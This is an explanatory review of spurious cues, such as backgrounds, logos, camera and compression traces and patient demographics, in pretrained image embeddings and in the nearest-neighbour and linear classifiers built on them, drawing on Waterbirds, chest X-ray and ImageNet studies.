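# Spurious cues in pretrained image embeddings and in the nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers built on them

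## What is a pretrained image embedding, and when is a cue in it spurious?

An image embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, called an encoder, computes from a picture. The encoder is pretrained if its developers trained it on a large, general collection of images before anyone used it for a particular task. Pictures with similar content tend to get similar embeddings, so a simple classifier can often sort them. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier looks up the most similar labelled pictures, and a linear classifier draws a single flat boundary through the space of embeddings. But embeddings also record things that a task should ignore. Most photographs of ducks show water, so a duck classifier built on embeddings may rely largely on the water. Researchers call such a cue spurious. Relying on it reduces accuracy only slightly on typical photographs, but greatly on photographs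 of ducks away from water, such as on a lawn.

A typical input picture, 224 pixels on each side in three colours, holds 150,528 numbers. An encoder reduces these to far fewer. The vision transformer, the usual design in recent encoders, cuts the picture into square patches (often 16 pixels wide), turns each patch into a vector, and mixes the vectors over a dozen or more layers. The embedding usually comes from an extra vector, tied to no patch, into which the layers mix information from all the patches. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) uses embeddings of 384 numbers for a small vision transformer and 768 for a larger one. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, gives 2,048. Nobody assigns a meaning to any of these numbers, and the information in them depends on what the developers trained the network to do.

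### How developers train an encoder

The oldest method uses class labels. ImageNet, the standard collection, has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Developers train a network to name the class, then discard its final layer and keep the vector that fed into it. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) recount in *DINOv3* that researchers noticed early on how well such features carried over to other tasks. Caron and colleagues see a drawback in labels, which reduce a rich picture to one concept from a fixed list.

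Self-supervised training uses a task derived from the images themselves instead of labels. In DINO, which Caron and colleagues introduced, the task is to match crops of the same photograph. The method takes two large crops and several small ones. A "student" copy of the network processes all of them, and a "teacher" copy processes only the large ones. Each copy produces a probability distribution over a long list of unnamed categories (65,536 by default), and training adjusts the student until its output for one crop agrees with the teacher's output for another crop of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Because the outputs would also agree perfectly if the network produced the same output for every image, the method recentres and sharpens the teacher's outputs to prevent this.

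Another made-up task is to fill in missing parts of a picture. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid 75% of the patches of each picture, trained an encoder and a small decoder to reconstruct the hidden pixels, and then discarded the decoder. Their encoder, MAE, reached 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet when they trained all its weights further for the task, but 73.5% when they kept its weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output. So an encoder can be a good starting point for further training even if a linear classifier can't separate its embeddings well. DINOv2 combined the matching of crops with masked prediction, and Siméoni and colleagues credit it as the first self-supervised encoder to equal or beat open versions of CLIP on a range of tasks. Their DINOv3 scales the approach to 7 billion parameters.

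CLIP gets its supervision from text, the remaining source. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million picture-text pairs collected from the internet. A batch of $N$ pairs gives $N^2$ combinations of a picture with a text, of which $N$ are real pairs. Training raises the similarity of the two embeddings in the real pairs and lowers it in the other $N^2 - N$ combinations. They used a batch size of 32,768, so each picture was compared with its own text and 32,767 wrong ones.

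These training methods now overlap. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) also starts from image-text pairs, but it judges separately whether each combination of image and text matches. It adds a captioning task and, for the last fifth of training, self-distillation and masked prediction like those in DINO and DINOv2.

### Classifying with a frozen encoder

A frozen encoder keeps the weights its developers gave it. The main reason to freeze an encoder is to save computation, since one pass through the network yields an embedding that can serve many tasks, as Siméoni and colleagues stress. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) describes the usual routine of saving all the embeddings to disk and then fitting a logistic regression to them. *CanViT* (2026) does much the same for five DINOv3 encoders, so training the classifier requires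 neither loading images nor running the encoder again. Freezing is sometimes unavoidable, because many practitioners can only access a model's outputs, through a paid interface, as Zhang and Ré (2022) point out in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*.

Both of the common classifiers rest on comparing directions. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$ the cosine similarity is

$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

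which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths.

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier stores the embeddings $z_i$ and labels $y_i$ of the training images. Given a new image with embedding $z$, it finds the set $\mathcal{N}_k$ of the $k$ stored embeddings most similar to $z$ and takes a weighted vote:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_k} \exp\!\big(s(z,z_i)/\tau\big)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = c].$$

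The temperature $\tau$ controls how much more the closest neighbours count. Caron and colleagues set it to 0.07 and found that $k = 20$ consistently worked best. At that temperature, a neighbour with similarity 0.80 has about 2.7 times the weight of one with similarity 0.73. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) still uses this protocol on ImageNet, with the same temperature. For several other datasets, it copies the label of the single nearest image.

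A linear probe replaces the stored images with one learned vector $w_c$ and one offset $b_c$ per class:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \,(w_c \cdot z + b_c).$$

Training chooses these to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the labelled embeddings. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the sign of $w \cdot z + b$, where $w$ is the difference between the two class vectors. With CLIP, one can skip training and use the embedding of a phrase such as "photo of a duck" as $w_c$, which is called zero-shot classification. The two kinds of classifier can have similar accuracy. On ImageNet, the small vision transformer of Caron and colleagues scored 74.5% with kNN and 77.0% with a linear probe.

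### What makes a cue spurious

Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird's bill, feet and plumage are core features, which define its class. The background, the camera and the time of day are nuisance attributes, which a classifier should ignore. A nuisance attribute becomes a spurious cue when it is correlated with the label in the dataset. *DDB* (2025) distinguishes core from spurious features causally: core features determine the correct label, while spurious ones are correlated with it because of some peculiarity of the dataset.

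Waterbirds really do spend their time near water, so bird type and background can be correlated even in photographs collected without any flaw. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls such correlations world-induced and separates them from sampling-induced ones, as when one photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. It also treats spuriousness as relative to the task. If the task were to name the habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird the spurious cue. A spurious cue can still be useful. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, neither of which causes the other. Both follow the phase of the moon, so the correlation is spurious in the strict sense but stable enough to predict with. A background cue can be just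 as dependable on average, but it fails on exceptions, and these may be common in a new place.

To see the exceptions one has to count them separately. A group is the set of all images that share one class and one value of the nuisance attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. If $a_g$ is a classifier's accuracy on group $g$ and $p_g$ is that group's share of the data, then

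$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g, \qquad \text{group gap} = \sum_g p_g a_g - \min_g a_g .$$

### Waterbirds and CelebA

The standard test case is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset, which includes an outline of each bird, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Water backgrounds are oceans or natural lakes, and land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. The dataset labels seabirds (such as gulls, puffins and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

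| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The four counts come from *ExMap* (2024). They add up to the 4,795 training images that Sagawa and colleagues report, match their figure of 56 for the smallest group, and reproduce the 95% split in both classes. Even so, a land background predicts a landbird much more reliably than a water background predicts a waterbird, because only 1.6% of the training images with a land background show a waterbird, while 15% of those with a water background show a landbird.

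A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training set right and every image in two of the four groups wrong. Real classifiers rely partly on the background. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-50 normally on Waterbirds, it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group, a group gap of 37.3 points.

Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted, because the test set has a different mix of groups from the training set. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background in the validation and test sets, to have enough images of the rare combinations to measure, and then weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. If a classifier is right on 99% of images with matching backgrounds and 60% of the others, its average accuracy is 97% with those weights and 79.5% as a plain count over the test images.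 The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is then either 37 points or 19.5. Worst-group accuracy is 60% both ways, so it is safer to compare between papers.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset. Its designers chose how strongly bird type and background are correlated. They could also vary the background independently of the bird, which is useful in an experiment but rarely possible with real photographs, where habitat, posture, distance and light change together. Four types of scene represent all land and water, and a picture of a lake may well include its wooded shore. The class labels may also contain errors. A table of CUB species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds, though all three are songbirds of dry land, and lists the Green-tailed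 Towhee as a land bird. The names of the three mislabelled birds all contain "tern", so a script probably assigned the labels by searching species names for words on a list of seabirds. If the table uses the original Waterbirds labels, a few of the dataset's "waterbirds" are land birds.

CelebA provides a test case with unedited photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the spurious cue. The 162,770 training images include 22,880 of blond women and only 1,387 of blond men.

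### Encoding a cue and using it

Researchers usually test whether embeddings record the background by training an attribute probe, a simple classifier that predicts the background instead of the bird. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) found that on Waterbirds a linear layer could predict both the type of bird and the background well from the frozen embeddings of three quite different encoders.

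A bird classifier built on those embeddings may not rely on the background, even if a probe can accurately predict the background from them. High probe accuracy shows that information is present, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts as a correlational finding, weaker than a causal claim about what a model computes with. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. By the middle layers, a linear probe on the vector that summarises the image was about 90% accurate, yet replacing that vector at the same depth did not change the network's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites similar evidence from language models. When experiments erased the information a probe had found, the probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how much the model's behaviour changed.

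A linear probe on frozen embeddings does not necessarily use every cue that the embeddings encode. If the water in a photo of a duck is replaced with grass and the encoder records the background, the embedding moves by some vector $\delta$, and the score of a two-class probe with weight vector $w$ changes by exactly $w \cdot \delta$. When $w$ is perpendicular to $\delta$, the score stays the same, so the probe does not use the background even though the embedding encodes it. Otherwise the background affects the score, and the predicted label flips if the change is large enough to outweigh the bird. Leakage is when a nuisance attribute encoded in the embedding affects the predictions in this way. A kNN classifier has no $w$ that could be trained to cancel $\delta$, so all of $\delta$ enters the cosine similarity with every stored image. The prediction changes if $\delta$ is large enough to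 bring in different neighbours and change the vote.

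## Which nuisance attributes can be read from image embeddings?

One way to test whether embeddings record backgrounds is to mask the object or its surroundings and see how the embedding changes. *Evaluating The Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Background/Foreground Removal* (2023) makes this comparison for self-supervised encoders, including DINOv2, MAE and SwAV, on four image-classification datasets. Such tests are hard to interpret because masking the object does not remove every trace of it. A mask that follows the object's outline can leave a hole in the same shape, and an imperfect mask leaves pieces of the object visible.

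A more direct test is to predict the background itself, as Darbinyan and colleagues did on Waterbirds with a trained linear layer. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) used CLIP as a zero-shot classifier on photographs of scenery. CLIP correctly classified 98% of closets, 96% of cemeteries and 76% of castles, choosing among more than a dozen kinds of scene. The same encoder recognised only 76% of the landbirds and 68% of the waterbirds in Waterbirds, though it had just two names to choose from.

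### Adding an object to a background

Pictures of bare scenery leave open how much of the background remains in the embedding once an object stands in front of it. To test this, Zaazou and Thomas made 300,000 composites by pasting random objects from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, onto random scenes from Places. For each composite they computed three embeddings of length 1: $v_a$ for the object, $v_b$ for the background and $v_{ab}$ for the composite. Their additivity score is the cosine similarity between the composite's embedding and the sum of the other two:

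$$S = \frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}.$$

For base-sized vision transformers, the average was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 and 0.75 for two encoders trained on ImageNet labels, 0.73 for MAE, and 0.66 for DINOv2. Larger transformers scored within 0.02 of these values.

A score of 1 would mean that the composite's embedding points exactly halfway between the object's and the background's. Replacing the background would then move the embedding in nearly the same direction whatever the object was. The vector $\delta$ from the previous section would be about the same for every bird, and a linear classifier could use or ignore the background along a single direction. Zaazou and Thomas conclude from the high scores of SigLIP 2 and CLIP that the background remains strongly encoded, and suggest that this may explain the background errors of such models.

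The scores alone don't establish this. Suppose an encoder ignored the background completely, so that $v_{ab} = v_a$. If $c = v_a \cdot v_b$ is the similarity between object and background, the score would be

$$S = \frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

This is 0.71 when $c = 0$, but it equals CLIP's 0.82 when $c = 0.34$ and SigLIP 2's 0.91 when $c = 0.66$. Zaazou and Thomas give no values of $c$ for images, but it is probably well above zero, since they note that the embeddings of natural images occupy a narrow cone. They do give values for a parallel test on text encoders, with pairs of words such as "bird" and "swamp". There $c$ averaged 0.61 in CLIP and 0.71 in SigLIP 2, so the scores would be about 0.90 and 0.92 if the encoders ignored one of the two words. The measured scores were 0.90 and 0.93. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, is clearly additive.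 Its $c$ averaged 0.03, so it would score 0.72 if one word had no effect, but its measured score was 0.99.

A low score doesn't show that the background is absent from the embedding either. If $c$ is not negative, an encoder that ignored the background would score at least 0.71. DINOv2's 0.66 therefore suggests that its embeddings of composites contain something found in neither the object's embedding nor the background's. For example, an encoder might shift the embedding in a different direction for each combination of object and background. A classifier could then still recover the background, even though the background would not add the same vector to every object's embedding.

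For CLIP, some evidence doesn't depend on the score. Zaazou and Thomas drew a two-dimensional map of CLIP's embeddings of birds on various backgrounds. The images clustered by background first, and by type of bird only within those clusters.

### Position, lettering and people

Besides backgrounds, image embeddings carry traces of the camera, image compression and, in pathology, the hospital that made the slide. They also carry information about where things are in the frame, which rarely matters for naming them. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) used linear regressions on frozen DINOv3 embeddings to predict 12 coordinates of people and animals in two sets of 10,000 images, and these explained 88% of the variance in position on average. The same regressions on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, explained 41% for people and 17% for animals.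 Since a probe can read some of this information from an untrained network, its accuracy is more informative when compared with that baseline.

Encoders differ in which attributes most affect similarity. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) looked for pairs of web images to which one encoder gave a cosine similarity above 0.8 and another gave one below 0.5. CLIP tended to give high similarity to images that showed the same type of object or contained the same text, even when their style and context differed. DINO gave more weight to visual resemblance. This evidence comes mainly from inspecting example pairs chosen because the encoders disagreed, so it doesn't show how often either pattern occurs.

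Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, traced such similarities back to parts of the images. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, it was actually reacting to the questioners' faces and could not answer when it did not see them. Kauffmann and colleagues apply the name to encoders that correctly rate two images as similar, but for irrelevant reasons. Their method, BiLRP, starts from the dot product of two embeddings, which is a sum of products of matching coordinates. It passes each product back through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the pairs of units that contributed to it. This gives each pair of patches, one from each image, a share of the similarity.

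Kauffmann and colleagues first applied the method to chest X-rays. They combined 2,597 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none of them with COVID-19, with 535 images from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of them positive. A classifier on the embeddings of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the separate classes) of 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%. It wrongly flagged 40% of the GitHub patients without COVID-19, though this figure is rough because it comes from only 25 test images. Using BiLRP, they traced the similarity between positive images to text-like annotations on both, and they conclude that the reliance on text made it hard to separate the GitHub patients with COVID-19 from those without. Because every NIH image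 was negative, the classifier could also use an image's source as a cue.

Kauffmann and colleagues then studied ordinary ImageNet photographs from 8 classes of truck and 16 of fish. CLIP's similarity between two garbage trucks came partly from a printed logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders that learn by matching altered copies of a photograph, relied on the truck. On the fish pictures, all three responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish, and CLIP responded to faces in particular. To see whether this affected predictions, they trained linear classifiers on the embeddings and tested them on truck pictures that all had a logo inserted, and on a subset of the fish pictures that all contained people.

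| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish, people present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and that of the other encoders by at most 0.6, which agrees with the BiLRP result. The fish results are less clear because pictures with people may be harder to classify, and even the encoder trained on labels lost 2.0 points on them. CLIP lost 2.7 points, barely more, despite the attention to faces. Only Barlow Twins, which lost 7.5 points, did much worse than the label-trained encoder.

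### Sex, age and race in chest X-rays

Embeddings of medical images can hold attributes that people can't easily see. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, a CLIP-type encoder for chest X-rays. They chose 480 images with equal numbers of patients in each category of sex, age and race, and trained attribute probes on the frozen network. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random member of a category above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes reached 0.92 for female patients, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists with over ten years of experience judged the same images. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and only slightly better than chance on race.

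Nuisance attributes can be read from X-ray embeddings even when the encoder didn't specialise in X-rays. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained linear attribute probes on images of 15,000 patients from Stanford's CheXpert dataset. They compared the general-purpose encoder DINOv2 with RAD-DINO, which specialises in radiology, and BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical image-text pairs.

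| Encoder | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| DINOv2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| RAD-DINO | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

RAD-DINO's pretraining data included CheXpert images, so the model's figures may be higher than they would be on X-rays from elsewhere. But on a second dataset, from the NIH, its embeddings also gave 1.00 for sex and 0.87 for age.

How well an attribute can be read from an embedding depends on the classifier used. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested a linear probe, a kNN classifier and a small neural network with one hidden layer on six CLIP-type encoders. For race, kNN scored between 0.53 and 0.62, close to chance, while the small network scored between 0.67 and 0.80. With the encoder CXR-CLIP, a linear probe predicted race at 0.82 and kNN at 0.55. This can happen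 when race affects the embedding along a direction that a probe can find but adds little to the distance between two images. With MedCLIP, a linear probe predicted sex at only 0.59, whereas the small network reached 0.94, so the embeddings contained information about sex, but not in a linear form. Two-dimensional maps of the embeddings showed no pattern by sex, race or age, so a map without visible clusters is poor evidence that an attribute is absent.

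Being able to read a patient attribute from an image embedding doesn't prove that a diagnostic classifier uses it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether classifiers use such attributes on 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital. They studied 24 patient attributes, 10 radiological findings (such as an enlarged heart) and six frozen encoders. For each attribute, they used linear regression to predict the embeddings from the attribute and subtracted the prediction. They then retrained the linear classifier for each finding and recorded how much its AUROC fell.

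Sex was the easiest attribute to read, at 0.942, but removing it lowered AUROC by less than 0.001. Race was read at 0.83, and removing it changed AUROC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it lowered AUROC by 0.018, the most of any attribute. The strength of the association between attribute and finding in the patient records explained about half of the variation in these losses, and ease of reading explained less than one additional percentage point. So a linear classifier depends mostly on the attributes correlated with its label. However, the losses may understate how much the original classifier used an attribute, because the retrained classifier can replace the missing information with correlated features.

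### When context helps and when it misleads

Background is often useful context that a classifier would do worse without. Kauffmann and colleagues accept that detecting people is useful for many tasks, though it harms the recognition of fish. An encoder used for many tasks needs to record scenery for the ones that depend on it. When Zaazou and Thomas trained CLIP to ignore backgrounds, it lost most of its ability to name scenes.

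Context misleads a classifier when its correlation with the label changes. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and that 95% of each appear on the matching background. A water background then multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 19. If the visible parts of a half-hidden bird favour a landbird by 9 to 1, a water background changes the odds to 19 to 9 for a waterbird, provided the two kinds of evidence are independent within each class. That inference is correct for the training data. Where background and species are unrelated, the odds remain 9 to 1 for a landbird, and a classifier that still uses the old correlation gets nine out of ten such birds wrong.

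A cue may also be missing in the cases where a classifier would be most useful. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. A classifier that relies on drains is therefore least reliable for patients who have not yet been treated. Sourget and colleagues tested six encoders and found that five detected pneumothorax better in patients with drains than in those without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a score that combines precision and recall. The drains may not account for the whole difference, because doctors tend to drain the larger collapses, which are also easier to see.

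Age is a harder case because many diseases are more common in older people. Askari and Golnari trained small neural networks on frozen BiomedCLIP embeddings to diagnose the CheXpert patients. The networks declared sick patients under 40 healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than sick patients in the largest age group. After the researchers erased the information about sex, race and age that a linear model could read from the embeddings, the difference fell to 5.4 points and overall AUROC dropped by about 0.02. With RAD-DINO embeddings, the difference fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Both results come from three training runs, and neither isolates the effect of age, because the researchers erased all three attributes together.

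Kim and colleagues found no such benefit when they removed age along with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The performance gaps between age groups hardly changed. But they measured performance by AUROC within each group, which depends only on how a classifier ranks patients of similar age against one another. If a classifier lowers the disease scores of all young patients by the same amount because of their age, more of the sick ones fall below the threshold for a diagnosis, but the group's AUROC stays the same.

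## Why does pretraining put these cues into the embedding?

An encoder tends to keep information that helps with its training task, and this often includes nuisance attributes. A background helps an encoder predict labels or captions when it is correlated with them. If the task is to match two crops of the same photograph, the background helps even without that correlation, because both crops show parts of the same scene. Most controlled experiments on these causes use attributes that people can't see, such as image compression, because researchers can easily change them in millions of pictures.

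### Correlations in the training data

People photograph different things in different ways. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that, among captioned web images, pictures about football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A network trained to predict captions can therefore reduce its errors slightly by detecting the focal length.

They also measured how strongly an image's class is associated with its JPEG settings. JPEG is a file format that saves space by discarding fine detail. One setting controls the overall quality and another controls how coarsely the file stores colour. Their measure was Cramér's V, which is 0 when two categories are independent and 1 when they are perfectly associated. For $n$ images, $r$ classes and $c$ settings,

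$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)}},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the observed counts are from those expected under independence. V was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the standard version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 22,000 classes and 14 million images.

Both values are small, and part of each may be due to chance. Even if class and compression were independent, random variation would make $\chi^2$ about $(r-1)(c-1)$. When there are fewer settings than classes, this gives a V of about $\sqrt{(r-1)/n}$, or 0.028 for ImageNet-1k and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k. If the published values include no correction for this, subtracting the square of the chance value from the square of the published value and taking the square root leaves about 0.038 and 0.054, so the correlation is still stronger in the larger dataset.

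Stojnić and colleagues then compared four encoder designs, using versions of each trained on each of the two datasets. The ImageNet-21k versions consistently encoded more about processing and cameras, and these attributes interfered more with their kNN predictions. But the two datasets also differ in size and number of classes, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the correlation.

For a controlled test, they recompressed ImageNet-1k, randomly assigning each class one of 22 JPEG settings (11 quality levels combined with two ways of storing colour). Each image received its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise, which makes V roughly equal to $p$. At $p = 1$, the setting narrows the possible classes from 1,000 to the roughly 45 that share it. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each version of the dataset.

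A linear probe predicted JPEG settings from the embeddings more accurately when the correlation was stronger. At $p = 0$, the probe's accuracy was close to chance and lower than on a network trained on the original ImageNet. Stronger correlations also interfered more with kNN predictions. Strong correlations noticeably reduced kNN accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test images, but weak ones did not. Accuracy rose on test images recompressed with the same pairing of class and setting as in training, so a developer who tested only on images from the same source as the training data would see an improvement.

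As the link between class and JPEG setting grew stronger, probes also became better at predicting attributes the researchers had not manipulated: how much an image had been resized, which company made the camera and the lens aperture. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the network learns to use low-level traces in general. This is plausible, since compression, resizing and lenses all alter fine pixel detail, and the same early filters could respond to all of them. The effect was similar when the researchers tied classes to resizing instead of compression, and when they trained vision transformers.

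Probes on the intermediate layers suggest how this happens. ResNet-50 has five blocks of layers, and every network examined already encoded the settings well after the second block. Probe accuracy peaked after the third block and then fell in a network trained on the original ImageNet, but kept rising in one trained with a strong correlation. Early layers apparently pick up such traces either way, and the correlation determines whether later layers discard them.

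Stojnić and colleagues also trained a network on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. A probe still predicted the JPEG settings of real test images with 29.9% accuracy, where chance is 16.7%. They suggest that the generator reproduces the processing traces in its own training data. But the same result could arise because training on only one compression setting does not make a network insensitive to others.

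### Captions and camera settings

CLIP-type encoders learn from captions, which have no fixed list of classes. To measure correlations between captions and camera metadata, Stojnić and colleagues took about 40 million images that still had this metadata from Re-LAION-2B, a web collection of captioned pictures, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. They then built three training sets of 6.4 million images that differed in how strongly a caption's topic was associated with the camera's manufacturer, aperture, exposure time and light sensitivity.

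The baseline was a random sample, with a V of 0.255. The stronger set (0.396) contained only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of camera settings. In the weaker set (0.166), the topics were evened out within each combination. These values are not comparable with those for ImageNet, because the attributes and the number of categories differ.

They trained a ResNet-50 with CLIP's method on each set. The stronger correlation consistently increased how much camera type interfered with image retrieval and how much processing interfered with kNN predictions. The weaker one tended to reduce both. ImageNet classification accuracy was highest with the weaker correlation and lowest with the stronger one. How well a probe could read the attributes showed no clear pattern, so an attribute probe alone would have missed the correlation's apparent effect on similarity.

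The same reasoning should apply to visible cues. Stojnić and colleagues mention earlier findings that freight cars in ImageNet often carry graffiti and that LAION's pictures of cardboard boxes often carry watermarks. No comparable experiment on visible cues exists at ImageNet's scale, because nobody can re-photograph the dataset with a different mix of backgrounds. Training on captions also puts backgrounds into the embedding more directly. A caption such as "a duck on a lake" names the setting, so an encoder trained to match it has to recognise lakes.

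### What matching two views preserves

Self-supervised encoders train without labels or captions, so correlations with them can't explain what the encoders retain. Many, such as DINO, learn by matching views of the same photograph, made with random augmentations such as cropping, flipping, blurring and colour changes. A property helps with this task if it differs between photographs but survives in both views.

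A view-matching encoder learns to match crops of the same photograph, and it can use any cue the crops share. If one crop of a duck photograph shows mostly the bird and another mostly the lake, both still have the same light, camera and compression, and probably some of the same water. Changing the colours of each crop independently makes colour a poor guide to which crops belong together, so training discourages the encoder from relying on it. The developers' choice of augmentations therefore partly determines what the encoder discards. Common augmentations don't replace the background, so training does little to make the encoder discard it. MAE also has to represent the background, because it learns by filling in hidden patches and scenery makes up many of the pixels it must reconstruct.

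*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 encoders, and its results fit this account. Linear probes on CLIP-type encoders could exceed 80% accuracy at predicting an image's compression, sharpening or resizing. Accuracy was generally lowest for self-supervised encoders, and Ramos and colleagues suspected that this was because of heavy augmentation. To check, they trained a CLIP-type encoder on 15 million image-text pairs with and without DINOv2's colour augmentations (random colour shifts, random conversion to greyscale, and blurring). The augmentations greatly reduced probe accuracy for processing attributes, and reduced it less consistently for camera attributes.

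Augmentation can't be the only factor, though. Ramos and colleagues note that SigLIP, a CLIP-type encoder trained without heavy augmentation, also encodes relatively little about JPEG compression.

Stojnić and colleagues tested augmentations one by one on ResNet-50s trained with ImageNet labels. Their default recipe already included RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations. Removing any one of these alterations usually made the network more sensitive to processing and cameras. Adding blur noticeably reduced its sensitivity to processing but barely changed its sensitivity to cameras. The combination of colour jitter, greyscale and blur worked best.

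| Measure | Chance | Default recipe | With jitter, greyscale and blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, JPEG settings | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Probe accuracy, resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Probe accuracy, camera make | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| Interference from JPEG settings | – | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Interference from resizing | – | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Interference from camera type | – | 3.5 | 1.6 |
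| kNN accuracy, ImageNet classes | 0.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% |

The interference scores are the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between cases where an attribute favours the right answer and cases where it favours wrong ones. All three fell by about half or more. Probe accuracy, measured from chance, fell less, by about a third for compression and resizing and by a fifth for camera make. So the attributes remained readable, but their influence on similarity shrank considerably. Accuracy in recognising classes fell by 0.9 points.

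One experiment trained its encoder on captions and the other on labels. Neither encoder was purely self-supervised, so the evidence that augmentation explains DINOv2's low sensitivity is indirect. Stojnić and colleagues also suggest that the DINO encoders are less sensitive because they don't learn to predict semantic labels, so correlations with labels can't bias them. The encoders remain somewhat sensitive because processing traces still help to match two views of one image.

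### Spurious connectivity

Augmentation can also make images from different classes look alike. If a random crop cuts the bird out of a picture, a waterbird on a lake and a landbird on a lake yield almost the same view. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, call this spurious connectivity. They treat every possible view as a point in a network and weight the link between two views by the probability that augmentation produces both from the same original image. The connectivity of two groups is the average weight of the links between them:

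- spurious connectivity $\alpha$ links groups with the same background but different classes;
- invariant connectivity $\beta$ links groups with the same class but different backgrounds;
- opposite connectivity $\gamma$ links groups that differ in both.

Let $\rho$ be the average weight within a group. In their simplified model, the four groups are equally large, and $\rho$ is greater than $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are both greater than $\gamma$. With one point per group, in the order landbird on land, waterbird on land, landbird on water and waterbird on water, the weights form the matrix

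$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \rho & \alpha & \beta & \gamma \\ \alpha & \rho & \gamma & \beta \\ \beta & \gamma & \rho & \alpha \\ \gamma & \beta & \alpha & \rho \end{pmatrix}.$$

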